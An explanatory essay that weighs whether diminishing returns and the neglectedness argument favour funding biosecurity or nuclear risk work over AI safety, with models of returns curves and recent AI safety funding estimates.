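# Neglectedness and diminishing returns in the choice between AI safety and other existential risks

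## What is the argument from neglectedness against putting AI first?

An existential risk is a risk that civilisation will permanently lose its future potential, either because humanity dies out or because it settles permanently into a much worse state. This definition comes from *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of the career guide by 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people who want their work to do as much good as possible. Three fields that try to reduce such risks come up throughout the debate. AI safety aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing a catastrophe, through technical research on controlling them and work on laws and institutions. Biosecurity aims to prevent and contain pandemics, including deliberately engineered ones. Nuclear risk reduction aims to make nuclear war less likely, and less destructive if it happens.

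Many people who choose careers or give money with existential risks in mind now put AI first. The main economic objection is that AI safety has been gaining money and workers, so the next dollar or recruit may do more good in work on another risk. This objection depends on the difference between average and marginal returns. A field's average return is the total good it does divided by the money or people in it, while its marginal return is the good that the next dollar or worker adds.

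Childhood vaccination shows how much the two can differ. According to 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, wider vaccination of children in sub-Saharan Africa in the 2000s could have prevented a death for roughly $300 at 2025 prices. Organisations such as Gavi, which pays for vaccines in poor countries, have since taken most of those opportunities, and the cheapest life-saving programmes now open to donors cost around $3,000 per life saved. Vaccination still does a great deal of good for its total cost, but new donors can't buy more of it at the old price.

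Economists call this pattern diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of resources achieves less than the one before. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2016), a researcher at Oxford University, compared doing good to mining gold in a talk. The first arrivals pick nuggets off the ground, the next need shovels, and later ones need large teams and heavy machinery. Cotton-Barratt applied this to AI safety, saying that the first book on superintelligence matters a good deal more than the 101st.

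### The framework behind the argument

The usual tool for comparing fields at the margin is the importance, tractability and neglectedness framework. Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and now goes by the name Coefficient Giving. EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an entry on the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, credits Cotton-Barratt with the quantitative version of late 2014. It writes the marginal return as a product of three ratios:

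- importance = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- tractability = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- neglectedness = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra dollar (or extra person)

"Percentage of the problem solved" stands below the line in the first ratio and above it in the second, so it cancels. "Percentage increase in resources" cancels between the second and the third. What remains is good done per extra dollar. In calculus notation, with V for the good done, S for the share of the problem solved and R for the resources already in the field:

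dV/dR = (dV/dS) × (R × dS/dR) × (1/R)

The last term is one divided by the resources the field already has. Cotton-Barratt admits that the factorisation is mathematically trivial, but it is useful because people can estimate the three parts more easily than the whole.

Suppose that solving 1% of a problem does 500 units of good, and that a 1% increase in the field's resources solves another 0.02% of the problem. If the field spends $100 million a year, an extra $1 million is a 1% increase, which solves 0.02% of the problem and does 10 units of good. If a field with the same importance and tractability spends $1 billion a year, the same $1 million is only a 0.1% increase, which solves 0.002% of the problem and does 1 unit of good, a tenth as much.

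A separate derivation reaches much the same conclusion. In an earlier essay on research into problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt calculated the benefit of an extra dollar as k × B ÷ z, where B is the benefit of having the solution a year sooner, z is total spending on the problem so far, and k measures tractability. k is roughly the probability of success by the time total spending reaches y, divided by the natural logarithm of y/z. The logarithm keeps k within a narrow range. An even chance of success by the time total spending has grown a thousandfold gives a k of about 0.07. A much more hopeful guess, a two-thirds chance by the time it has grown a hundredfold, only doubles k to about 0.14. Spending, by contrast, differs between fields by factors of hundreds or thousands, so neglectedness strongly affects these comparisons, provided that the problem can be solved at all.

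That proviso matters because a field can be small for good reasons. Almost nobody works on perpetual motion machines, for example, because they are impossible. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* therefore treats neglectedness as a good sign only where others have neglected a problem for bad reasons, such as when the people it would harm are not yet born and cannot vote or buy anything.

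### The argument, step by step

The case for putting AI first is that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn to do a wide range of tasks as humans do, may arrive within a few years, and that the time to influence it is before laws and norms settle. On those grounds, 80,000 Hours concluded in *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) that most of the very best careers for doing good now involve helping the transition to AGI go well, though it did not think that everybody should work on AI. Part of its reasoning was that people had so far done only a fairly limited amount of work on the risks. So neglectedness was at first a reason to work on AI safety, and anyone who accepted that reason has to reconsider its strength as the field grows.

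The argument against putting AI first then runs as follows.

1. Money and people enter AI safety faster than they enter biosecurity, nuclear risk reduction and similar fields.
2. Funders and workers tend to take the best opportunities first, so later arrivals find weaker ones.
3. The marginal return in AI safety therefore falls, unless something else raises the value of the work in the meantime.
4. The other fields have had no comparable inflow, so their marginal returns have fallen less, or have not fallen at all.
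5. If this goes on long enough, the marginal return in AI safety drops to the level of the next-best field.
6. Beyond that point, a person or a fund that wants to do the most good should put the next year of work or the next dollar into the other field. For people whose skills suit the other field unusually well, the switch comes sooner; economists would speak of their comparative advantage.

The argument from neglectedness can hold even if AI is a greater danger than pandemics or nuclear war. In a talk, Cotton-Barratt distinguishes absolute priority, how much the world should spend on a problem in total, from marginal priority, how valuable more spending would be given what others already spend. He imagines two gold deposits, a small one that is easy to dig and a large one that is harder. It makes sense to send the first person to the small deposit and the next ten to the large one, so which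 deposit has priority depends on how many people are already at each. Similarly, someone can believe that AI deserves more of the world's total effort than any other risk and still send the next $1 million to biosecurity.

The conclusion is also compatible with work close to AI, since under step 6, people should go to whichever field has the better marginal return. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, William MacAskill, the philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours, argues for moving into neglected questions such as the welfare of AI systems, the concentration of human power and the governance of space. He thinks that people entering these areas are generally more valuable than additional people in technical safety or safety-related governance. His argument uses neglectedness against the established core of AI safety while keeping the transition to AGI as the central concern.

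### A relative and an absolute rise in marginal value

If returns diminish, an inflow of resources into AI safety lowers the marginal return there, but it does not by itself change the marginal return in biosecurity or nuclear work. That return rises only if resources leave those fields, or if resources that would otherwise have gone to them go to AI instead. The common claim that the rush into AI has made work on other risks more valuable conflates a fall in the return to AI safety work with a rise in the return to other work.

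The earlier example can show the difference, using invented numbers. Suppose the other field spends $100 million a year, and an extra $1 million does 10 units of good there. Suppose also that AI safety starts at the same size, but its importance and tractability together make it twenty times better per dollar.

| Situation | AI safety spending | Other field's spending | Good per extra $1 million in AI safety | Good per extra $1 million in the other field |
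|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $100 million | $100 million | 200 | 10 |
| AI safety grows with new money only | $1 billion | $100 million | 20 | 10 |
| AI safety grows to the same size, taking $50 million from the other field | $1 billion | $50 million | 20 | 20 |

In the second row, the advantage of AI safety has shrunk from twenty times to two, although $1 million in the other field buys exactly what it bought before. If AI safety grew only through new money, its funding would have to reach $2 billion before the two fields were level. In the third row they are level at $1 billion, because the other field has lost $50 million, which doubled its marginal return.

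A donor with a fixed sum to give to one field or the other needs to know only the ratio, but for other decisions it matters how the ratio came about. A nuclear specialist who hears that billions of new dollars have gone into AI safety has learned that moving to that field is less attractive than it was, but has no reason to think that nuclear work now achieves more. The same is true of a donor deciding whether to give to nuclear work or keep the money for later.

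Some fields have become more neglected in absolute terms because they lost support they once had. When 80,000 Hours turned to AGI, it said that it would do little or no research into careers outside AI-related areas, and that other areas would be more neglected as a result. Nuclear policy lost money when the MacArthur Foundation, a large American philanthropy, withdrew. *Here's the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up*, a post on the EA Forum, urges a donor to fund the best of the opportunities that MacArthur abandoned, but leaves open whether this would beat funding AI safety or biosecurity. An extra dollar can do much more good in a field than it used to and still do more good elsewhere.

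Other funders may react to a donation, which complicates both claims. Cotton-Barratt's earlier essay assumes for simplicity that they do not, but notes that new money can draw in more by showing that an area is worthwhile, or lead others to give less by using up the good opportunities. A donor who moves $1 million from AI safety to nuclear work may therefore increase total nuclear funding by more or less than $1 million.

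### What the argument depends on

The arithmetic above assumes logarithmic returns, meaning that a 1% increase in resources solves the same share of the problem however large the field already is. Cotton-Barratt has argued that expected returns on a problem of unknown difficulty should often look roughly like this. Returns fall faster or more slowly on other curves, such as those in the isoelastic family. If every dollar solved the same amount, the tractability term would grow in proportion to R and cancel the 1/R, so the size of the field would not affect the value of an extra dollar. The essay *against neglectedness* argues that 80,000 Hours gives neglectedness too much weight and offers very little reason for doing so.

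Donny Feng, in a post on the EA Forum, goes further and argues that many fields follow an S-shaped curve, with returns that rise before they fall. In Feng's view, diminishing returns are a good assumption for work made up of independent pieces, such as handing out malaria bed nets. The assumption fits less well when a project needs a large investment before anything happens, or when each adopter of a standard makes it more useful to the others; Feng's examples of the latter include AI safety laws. 80,000 Hours accepts that returns can increase, but expects this mostly inside single organisations or in fields with fewer than 100 people. It estimates that around 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, so by its rule of thumb that part of AI safety should be past the stage of increasing returns.

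The size of each field is harder to establish than the formula makes it seem. 80,000 Hours estimates that philanthropists give about $1 billion to pandemic prevention, while all spending aimed at reducing the chance of the worst pandemics is probably under $10 billion. Biosecurity could therefore look up to ten times more or less neglected, depending on which figure is used. The relevant spending is whatever does the same work as the next dollar would, and much of it can come from people with other aims. For example, most progress against ageing probably comes from general biomedical research rather than the few institutes that study ageing itself. The relevant period also depends on the work being funded. Bed nets wear out after about two years, so only what donors spent over those two years counts, but a malaria vaccine has to be invented only once, so the whole history of research counts.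 If all past spending counts, nuclear risk reduction has a much longer record to add up than AI safety, since it goes back to the 1950s.

Finally, the argument assumes that the AI problem stays the same as resources grow, which may be false. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker, says in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) that advances in AI had been increasing the returns to technical safety work, and that it was slow to act on this but was now catching up. More capable models give researchers better tools and make the dangers easier to study. If spending in a field and the product of its importance and tractability both grow tenfold, the marginal return stays the same. Coefficient Giving has an interest in saying this, since it was asking other donors to join it, but the mechanism is plausible, and step 3 fails if it is strong enough. Advances in AI can also raise the returns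 to work in other fields. The same article cites a survey in which domain experts and skilled forecasters estimated that AI able to match top virologists on certain tests would raise the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic fivefold by 2028. A rise like that increases the importance of biosecurity as well as AI safety.

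## How quickly do returns fall as a field grows?

The argument from neglectedness works only if the marginal return in AI safety falls quickly. If the return halves each time spending doubles, a few years of growth can erase a large lead over biosecurity or nuclear work, whereas a drop of a quarter per doubling would leave much of the lead in place. The formula of importance, tractability and neglectedness can't settle which rate is right. The EA Forum post *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* points out that the formula holds whatever shape the returns curve has, so the assumption of logarithmic returns has to be justified separately.

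### One problem of unknown difficulty

Cotton-Barratt begins with a problem that needs solving only once, such as designing an economical fusion reactor. He assumes that it has a fixed difficulty D. Spending less than D achieves nothing, and spending D solves the problem. Nobody knows D, even to the nearest factor of ten. As a rough test, he suggests that the model suits cases where no range from X to 10X has more than a 30% chance of containing D.

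Under that much uncertainty, a reasonable simplification is to set a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest y, and to treat each doubling in between as equally likely to contain the answer. The chance of success by the time total spending reaches z is then

P(z) = ln(z/x) ÷ ln(y/x)

Suppose that solving a problem could cost anywhere from $1 million to $10 billion, with each tenfold range equally likely. Each tenfold rise in spending then adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success, and each doubling adds about 7.5. Doubling from $1 million costs only $1 million, but doubling from $1 billion costs $1 billion. If z is the amount already spent, and x and y are the lowest and highest possible costs of solving the problem, one more dollar raises the chance of success by about 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/x)). This gain is proportional to 1/z, so returns are logarithmic.

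That is the chance as judged before the work starts. Once people have spent z without success, they know that D is larger than z, and the chance per extra dollar becomes 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z)). In the example, after $100 million of unsuccessful spending, another $1 million has about a 0.22% chance of solving the problem, compared with 0.11% as judged beforehand. This chance starts to rise once z passes about 37% of y, but only because the model sets a sharp upper limit on the difficulty. A Pareto distribution, which has a long tail and no upper limit, gives a chance of α/z, where a higher α means a thinner tail.

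The model doesn't fit every kind of work. If a project includes a routine part that needs 1,000 units, it can't succeed with fewer. If a slow but certain method needs 100,000 units, the chance of success jumps at that point. Cotton-Barratt also excludes tasks that repeat a known step many times, such as giving every child a laptop, because people can estimate their cost fairly well. Within existential risk, stockpiling masks against a pandemic resembles the laptops, whereas working out how to control a superintelligent AI is more like fusion, so the case for logarithmic returns is stronger for the AI work.

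### A field of many separate problems

In hindsight, the returns curve for a single problem of this kind has one step, and only uncertainty beforehand makes it smooth. Cotton-Barratt argues that a whole field can show roughly logarithmic returns even in hindsight if it contains many dissimilar problems whose difficulties range fairly smoothly over several orders of magnitude. Harder problems must also not be systematically more or less valuable than easier ones, and no single discovery can be far more valuable than the rest. Problems that take between 10 and 100 units of work will then be about as numerous, and together about as valuable, as those that take between 100 and 1,000, but the second group will take ten times as much work.

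He gives the example of a field with 100 equally valuable problems. The easiest takes 1 unit of work and each of the others is 1.05 times as hard as the one before, so the hardest takes about 125 units. The first 50 problems take about 209 units in total and the next 50 take about 2,400, more than eleven times as much work for the same benefit. (Cotton-Barratt gives a total of 2,484 units for the field, which leaves out the hardest problem; all 100 add up to 2,610.) If people solve the problems in order of difficulty, progress looks like this:

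| Total work so far | Problems solved | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 36 | |
| 200 | 49 | 13 |
| 400 | 62 | 13 |
| 800 | 76 | 14 |
| 1,600 | 90 | 14 |

If we ignore rounding to whole problems, the number solved after R units of work is ln(1 + R/20) ÷ ln(1.05), so the marginal return is proportional to 1 ÷ (R + 20). The marginal return hardly falls while R is well below 20, and the logarithmic pattern appears only later. Cotton-Barratt warns that the logarithmic law can fail near the beginning or the end of a field.

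People rarely know which problems are easiest, so Cotton-Barratt also considers the opposite extreme, in which they have no idea and work equally on all 100 problems at once. Returns then fall somewhat more slowly than the logarithmic rule predicts, because each solved problem frees effort for the ones that remain. Between 200 and 1,000 units of work, the marginal return falls to about a quarter of its earlier value instead of a fifth. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, it falls by a factor of 1.4 instead of 2, though with 200 problems that factor is 1.9. Cotton-Barratt suspects that the slower fall is mostly an artefact of the model, since work in a real field tends to raise new questions faster than it answers old ones. But his model leaves out new questions, and they would also slow the fall in returns if some of them were easy.

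The condition about single discoveries may fail in AI safety. If one breakthrough in controlling advanced AI would be worth more than everything else in the field, returns would not follow a smooth curve, even in hindsight. For such cases, Cotton-Barratt advises going back to the model of one problem, where returns are still logarithmic in expectation.

### Patterns in science and industry

If resources grow exponentially and returns are logarithmic, results should grow linearly over time. Cotton-Barratt found that the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had already reported this pattern in 1978, with first-rate scientific discoveries growing linearly while the resources behind them grew exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States have followed a similar path. Cotton-Barratt also cites experience curves, in which the cost of making a product falls by a fixed percentage each time total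 production doubles, and surveys in which quality of life rises roughly with the logarithm of consumption.

These examples vary in how well they support the law. Cotton-Barratt grants that the drug figures may be partly due to something other than easy discoveries running out. To derive experience curves, he has to assume that effort spent on learning grows with production and that the effects of separate improvements multiply. The consumption data concern what people buy for themselves, so they are weak evidence about research.

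Cotton-Barratt cites a result from Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with the total number of contributors and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in young ones. On a square-root curve, doubling the results takes four times as many people, and the marginal return falls by 29% when the number of people doubles. AI safety is young, so if the pattern carries over, its returns would fall more slowly than under the logarithmic rule. But Cotton-Barratt doubts that a count of leading contributors measures progress well.

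### Isoelastic returns

Constant, square-root and logarithmic returns all belong to the isoelastic family, in which the marginal return is proportional to R^(−η) and so falls faster when η is higher. Every dollar does the same good when η = 0, while returns follow a square-root curve when η = 0.5 and are logarithmic when η = 1.

The exponent η depends on how common good opportunities are compared with excellent ones. Suppose that a funder ranks every way to spend a dollar by its cost-effectiveness q, the good it does per dollar, and works down from the top. Suppose also that the opportunities follow a Pareto distribution, so that the amount of money the funder can spend at a cost-effectiveness of q or better is

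E(q) = M × (m/q)^α

Here m is the cost-effectiveness of the worst opportunity, M is the amount that all of them together could absorb, and α measures how quickly opportunities thin out towards the top. After spending E, the funder has worked down to cost-effectiveness q. Solving for q gives the marginal return:

q = m × (E/M)^(−1/α)

This is an isoelastic curve with η = 1/α. If α is 1, returns are logarithmic, and a funder who halves the standard for a grant can spend twice as much in total. If α is about 2.7 (η = 0.375), the same change lets the funder spend more than six times as much, because so many opportunities are just below the best.

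When η is 1 or more, the formula also gives the first dollars an infinite total value, so it can't hold all the way down to zero spending. In the example of 100 problems, the extra 20 in the marginal return keeps that value finite.

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, used η = 0.375 in 2021 for the global health opportunities that the charity evaluator GiveWell finds. On that curve, doubling expected funding lowers the marginal return by 23%. In a spreadsheet, Open Philanthropy applies the same exponent to health and income programmes in low-income countries, and 0.5 to health in the developed world. It assumes that at $1 billion a year, the last dollar spent on health in low-income countries does 800 times as much good as giving a dollar to someone who earns $50,000. On the curve, that multiple falls to about 620 at $2 billion a year and 340 at $10 billion.

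Research and advocacy depend more on people, and Open Philanthropy initially assumed that their returns are closer to logarithmic. It has also described logarithmic returns as its default for grant-making. Berger and Favaloro (2022), in *Update on Our Planned Allocation to GiveWell's Recommended Charities in 2022*, explain the difference with hypothetical figures. A charity that hands out bed nets can spend a second $10 million in a district with slightly less malaria, so its cost-effectiveness might fall from 1,100 to 1,000 in the same units. A charity that researches new malaria treatments may not find enough specialists to hire with a second $10 million, so its cost-effectiveness might fall from 2,000 to 500.

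AI safety consists largely of research and policy work, so 0.375 is probably too low for it. But nobody has shown that the right figure is 1, and the choice of figure has large consequences.

| Returns curve | Fall in marginal return when spending doubles | Fall when spending rises tenfold | Growth in spending that erases a twentyfold lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.375 (GiveWell's opportunities) | 23% | 58% | about 2,900 times |
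| η = 0.5 (square root) | 29% | 68% | 400 times |
| η = 1 (logarithmic) | 50% | 90% | 20 times |

The last column uses the earlier invented case of two $100 million fields, in which logarithmic returns made the two equally good choices once AI safety reached $2 billion. On the square-root curve, AI safety would have to reach $40 billion, and with η = 0.375 nearly $300 billion. So someone can accept that returns in AI safety are diminishing and still deny that its growth has made another field the better choice.

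Returns usually fall more slowly across a whole field than within any one part of it, because money can move between the parts. For example, a programme might give cash to poor households in many districts, with logarithmic returns in each. The first $1 million goes to the district where it does the most good, and the second $1 million is split between that district and the next best, so returns fall more slowly than they would if all the money went to one district. Similarly, research into the inner workings of AI models could be running out of good uses for more money while AI safety as a whole still had some, as long as funders could start other lines of work.

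### When a small field is not the better choice

Even if returns diminish in every field, the smaller of two fields does not necessarily have the higher marginal return, because the larger one may be more important or more tractable in proportion to its budget.

If funders were well informed and shared the same aims, they would move money to wherever an extra dollar did the most good, until marginal returns were equal in every field they funded. A field's size would then be no guide to the value of an extra dollar. A field would get no money only if its first dollar did less good than the last dollar spent elsewhere, so the most neglected problems would be the worst ones to fund.

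Real funders are neither that well informed nor that united. Defenders of the usual method can also answer that it compares fields only after allowing for importance and tractability. This works if the person comparing them knows at least as much as everyone else. But suppose the marginal return is (P + u) ÷ R, where P is the importance and tractability a donor can see, u is what the donor has missed, and R is the money already in the field. If other funders can see some of u, they will give more where it is high. A donor who finds two fields equally promising, but sees far more money in one, should then suspect that the better-funded field is better than it looks. This offsets part of the advantage that the other field gets from its smaller R.

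People on both sides of this dispute agree that the reason for the neglect matters. Emily Oehlsen, then Open Philanthropy's managing director, uses lead poisoning as an example in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (2024). Oehlsen estimates that philanthropists spend about 45 cents on it for each year of healthy life lost, around a hundredth of the figure for malaria and tuberculosis and at most a thousandth of the figure for cancer. Cancer probably gets more partly because the victims of the other three live mostly in poorer countries. There were also cheap ways to reduce lead poisoning. In Bangladesh, researchers and the government tackled the use of a lead compound to brighten turmeric, and the share of contaminated samples fell from 47% in 2019 to zero in 2021. Oehlsen warns that the spending ratio doesn't measure tractability. This example was also chosen to illustrate the method,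 so it can't show how often the method works.

Neglect of existential risks is often explained by the fact that future people can't vote or pay. This applies to pandemics and nuclear war as much as to AI, so it can't explain why one of these fields has more money than another. Some of the difference may come from funders who weigh the fields against each other. Oehlsen describes how Open Philanthropy tries to equalise marginal returns across its health programmes. If a grant-maker does the same across existential risks, its larger budget for one of them reflects a judgement about where money does more good, and a donor with similar values should not treat the smaller budgets as neglect. Government budgets follow other aims, so a donor can learn less from them about where money does more good.

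A field can also be small because people looked at it and found no way to make progress. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that differences in tractability are usually limited. Someone who thinks one problem is a hundred times more tractable than another must believe that the first is unusually tractable, that returns are far from logarithmic, or that nobody has a feasible plan for the second. The last is plausible for some aims, such as complete nuclear disarmament. But the fact that few people do more modest work on nuclear risk is not enough reason to think that work is a hundred times less tractable.

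### Thresholds and increasing returns

Economists have reason to expect diminishing or constant returns among competing firms, because a firm whose unit costs fell as it grew would keep expanding and undercutting its rivals until its unit costs stopped falling. Charities face less of this pressure. A research institute that would be much more productive at twice its size may have no way to prove it, and many donors would not look at the evidence if it had any. Some fields could therefore stay at a size where the next dollar does more good than the last one did.

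Fixed costs can have this effect. The first donor who wanted to fund the best health charity had to pay for a careful comparison, which later donors could use for free. Voting is a more extreme example. If a bill needs 51 votes and everyone knows how each member will vote, neither the 31st vote nor the 52nd achieves anything by itself.

Cotton-Barratt's model of a single problem shows why thresholds often matter less than this suggests. The model includes only a threshold, but expected returns still diminish across the plausible range because nobody knows where the threshold lies. A threshold undermines the case for a neglected field mainly when people know roughly where it is and that the field is still below it. For example, a biosecurity group that has raised $5 million of the $30 million it needs to build a laboratory may gain almost nothing from another $1 million, unless other donors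 will supply the rest.

People who see diminishing returns as the normal case gave several replies to critics who suggested that returns might increase. The most persuasive is that there are physical limits to how much good money can do. Someone may find a way to save a life for $100, but $1 trillion spent at that price would save 10 billion people, more than are alive. Likewise, the probability of extinction can't fall below zero. Very good opportunities must therefore run out at some scale, though this doesn't show that a field with $50 million a year has reached it. The defenders also argued that when projects vary widely in value and each can use only a limited amount of money, funding the best ones first produces diminishing returns overall, even if single projects become more efficient as they grow.

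The defenders' other replies were weaker. They cited research on lobbying as evidence of diminishing returns, but the critic answered that it showed lobbying to be more effective on issues with little public attention, not that a second dollar on the same issue buys less than the first. Both sides accepted that recruits to a social movement bring in further recruits, but this compounding growth gives increasing returns to scale only if each recruit takes fewer resources to win as the movement grows. The defenders also appealed to past successes in choosing causes by neglectedness, without listing any.

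### Do ideas get harder to find?

The defenders' main empirical evidence came from the economics of research. In 2020, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues argued that research productivity had been falling for decades across many industries. In their best-known case, doubling the number of transistors on a computer chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The critic replied that the number of transistors on a chip had grown about a million-fold over the same period, so each researcher was adding about 58,000 times as many transistors a year. Whether productivity has fallen or risen therefore depends on whether progress is measured by percentage growth or by the number of transistors added.

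Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, survey ways to estimate the standard model of this process, which comes from the economist Charles Jones:

(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

A is the level of technology, I is research effort, and θ is a constant. A positive β means that each percentage gain becomes harder as technology advances. A λ below 1 means that doubling research effort less than doubles the speed of progress, because people working at the same time partly duplicate or obstruct each other's work.

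The model makes the disagreement about transistors precise. If λ is 1 and the starting level is small, A grows in proportion to total past effort raised to the power 1/β. If the good done is proportional to the logarithm of A, returns to total effort are logarithmic. If it is proportional to A itself, returns diminish when β is above 1 and increase when β is below 1. For work on existential risk, the good done is a reduction in the probability of catastrophe, and there is no obvious reason for that reduction to be proportional to either the percentage gain or the absolute gain in knowledge.

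When a field grows quickly, λ may matter more than β, because the number of researchers can double before their stock of ideas has changed much. With A held fixed, the marginal effect of effort on the speed of progress is proportional to I^(λ−1), which is an isoelastic curve with η = 1 − λ. If λ were 0.5, doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by 41% and lower the marginal return by 29%. Erdil and colleagues cite one meta-analysis that found fairly strong diminishing returns to research effort at a given time, and another that found only weakly diminishing returns as the stock of ideas grows. On that evidence, a sudden influx of people is a clearer reason to expect lower returns than good ideas running out.

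The estimates are fragile, however. Erdil and colleagues report that in many fields, no available measure of research effort fits the data significantly better than the assumption that effort has no effect. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the chess program Stockfish improved sharply in 2020 after its developers added neural networks. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists several objections to the claim that ideas are getting harder to find: that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce, that the measurements are flawed, and that new technologies have become less disruptive while research has stayed as efficient. Other researchers have criticised each of these objections.

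The choice of whom to count as working on a problem is especially likely to distort estimates of diminishing returns in a young field. Erdil and colleagues note that a narrow count can grow much faster than a broad one because it starts from a lower base. For AI safety, a narrow count would include only people employed explicitly to reduce catastrophic risks from AI, while a broad one might add academics and engineers who work on making AI systems reliable. If the narrow count rises tenfold while the broad one doubles, the same results will look like a steep fall in productivity on the narrow count but a mild one on the broad count.

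## How much money and how many people now go into AI safety?

Philanthropists gave roughly $570 million to AI safety in 2025 and may commit around $1.9 billion in 2026. The most detailed count of people, from 2025, found about 1,100 full-time workers. All these figures could be fairly inaccurate, and the amounts of money are easy to misread because money spent, committed and pledged often appear side by side. An organisation has spent money once it has paid for salaries, computers and so on. A funder commits money when it agrees to a grant, which may run for several years. A pledge is a promise of future giving, often with no known date or recipient.

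### Grants from philanthropists

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving. Its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and helping new organisations to start) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and would commit over $1 billion in 2026 if it stayed on track. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

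Very large grants account for much of the rise. Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new organisation under Geoffrey Irving that will work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend). Coefficient Giving's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. Decisions have become faster too. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. An institute to draw mathematicians into AI safety got its first $10 million just 12 days after the first conversation.

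Because these are commitments, grantees will spend much of the money after 2026. If, for illustration, grantees spent half of each grant in the year of the award and half in the next, they would have spent about $260 million in 2025 and would spend about $675 million in 2026. In 2027 they would spend $1 billion, even if Coefficient Giving's new commitments stopped growing.

Some of the increase will pay for things other than extra researchers. Coefficient Giving encourages the organisations it funds to budget more for compute, the processing power that AI experiments need, and for higher salaries to compete for talented staff. More compute can let the same people do more research. But if a grant raises the pay of someone who would have done the work anyway, the field spends more without producing more research. Coefficient Giving also wants organisations to expand in 2026 so that they can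 make good use of a possible wave of new donations later.

Other donors are smaller but have been growing at a similar rate. In July 2026, Manifund, a nonprofit that helps donors find and fund projects, listed 13 funders of AI safety, with the amount each gave in 2025 and the amount Manifund expected each to give in 2026.

| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
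| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AISTOF | about 15 | 40 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
| Four smaller funders | about 7 | 33 |
| Total | about 570 | about 1,850 |

On these figures, giving more than tripled in a year. The totals count some money twice because a few of the funders give to one another, but Manifund does not think this changes the overall picture. Manifund's 2025 figure for Coefficient Giving is higher than Coefficient Giving's own $351 million, perhaps because it also covers grants for AI policy. The entry for the Survival and Flourishing Fund seems to include all of the fund's causes. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, a post on the EA Forum, sorted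 the 89 organisations the fund supported that year by cause and estimated that AI received 86% of about $34 million, or $29 million.

The 2026 column is much less certain. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a version of the same list on the EA Forum, explains how some of the estimates were made. For Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, it extrapolates a full year of giving from the total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. Doubling that rise gives about $350 million, but Manifund's table lists $200 million. For the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the bulletin mentions a plan to give $20–40 million, but the table lists $64 million. So the 2026 total could easily be a few hundred million dollars too high or too low, even if the most doubtful entry, the $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, is right.

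### How much of the OpenAI Foundation's money is for AI safety?

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, is on paper the richest charity in the United States. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the foundation's tax filing valued its holdings at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. Nearly all of this was shares in OpenAI or rights to them. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million on hand and gave away about $41 million during the year.

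The OpenAI Foundation's grants have since grown quickly. In March 2026 its board chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026) that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year. This included the first part of a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and "AI resilience", the foundation's name for preparing society for the risks of AI. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same filing.

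Most of that money is for things other than AI safety. The $1 billion covers life sciences, jobs and the economy, community programmes, and AI resilience. AI resilience covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the effects of AI on young people, and "model safety", the part closest to AI safety in the usual sense. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs the resilience programme, reported more than $130 million in grants nearing completion across its four areas. If each area got an equal share, model safety would receive about $33 million, or 3% of the year's $1 billion. The foundation has not published the actual split. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended mainly on solving the technical problem of alignment, and that the foundation now considers this only one part of the task. So there is little reason to assume that most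 of the $25 billion will go to model safety.

The foundation's other programmes were further along than model safety. It announced $100 million for life sciences in April 2026. In September it added more than $125 million for scientific datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026), and in October it gave $50 million to 163 community groups (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). In August it was still advertising for a "founding grantmaker" for the model safety programme (OpenAI Foundation, *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*).

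Manifund's $250 million is a guess based on the $130 million in resilience grants and the planned $1 billion across all causes. It probably includes some money for work on pandemics, cybersecurity and children rather than AI safety. Replacing it with $33 million would lower the total for all 13 funders in 2026 from about $1.85 billion to about $1.64 billion.

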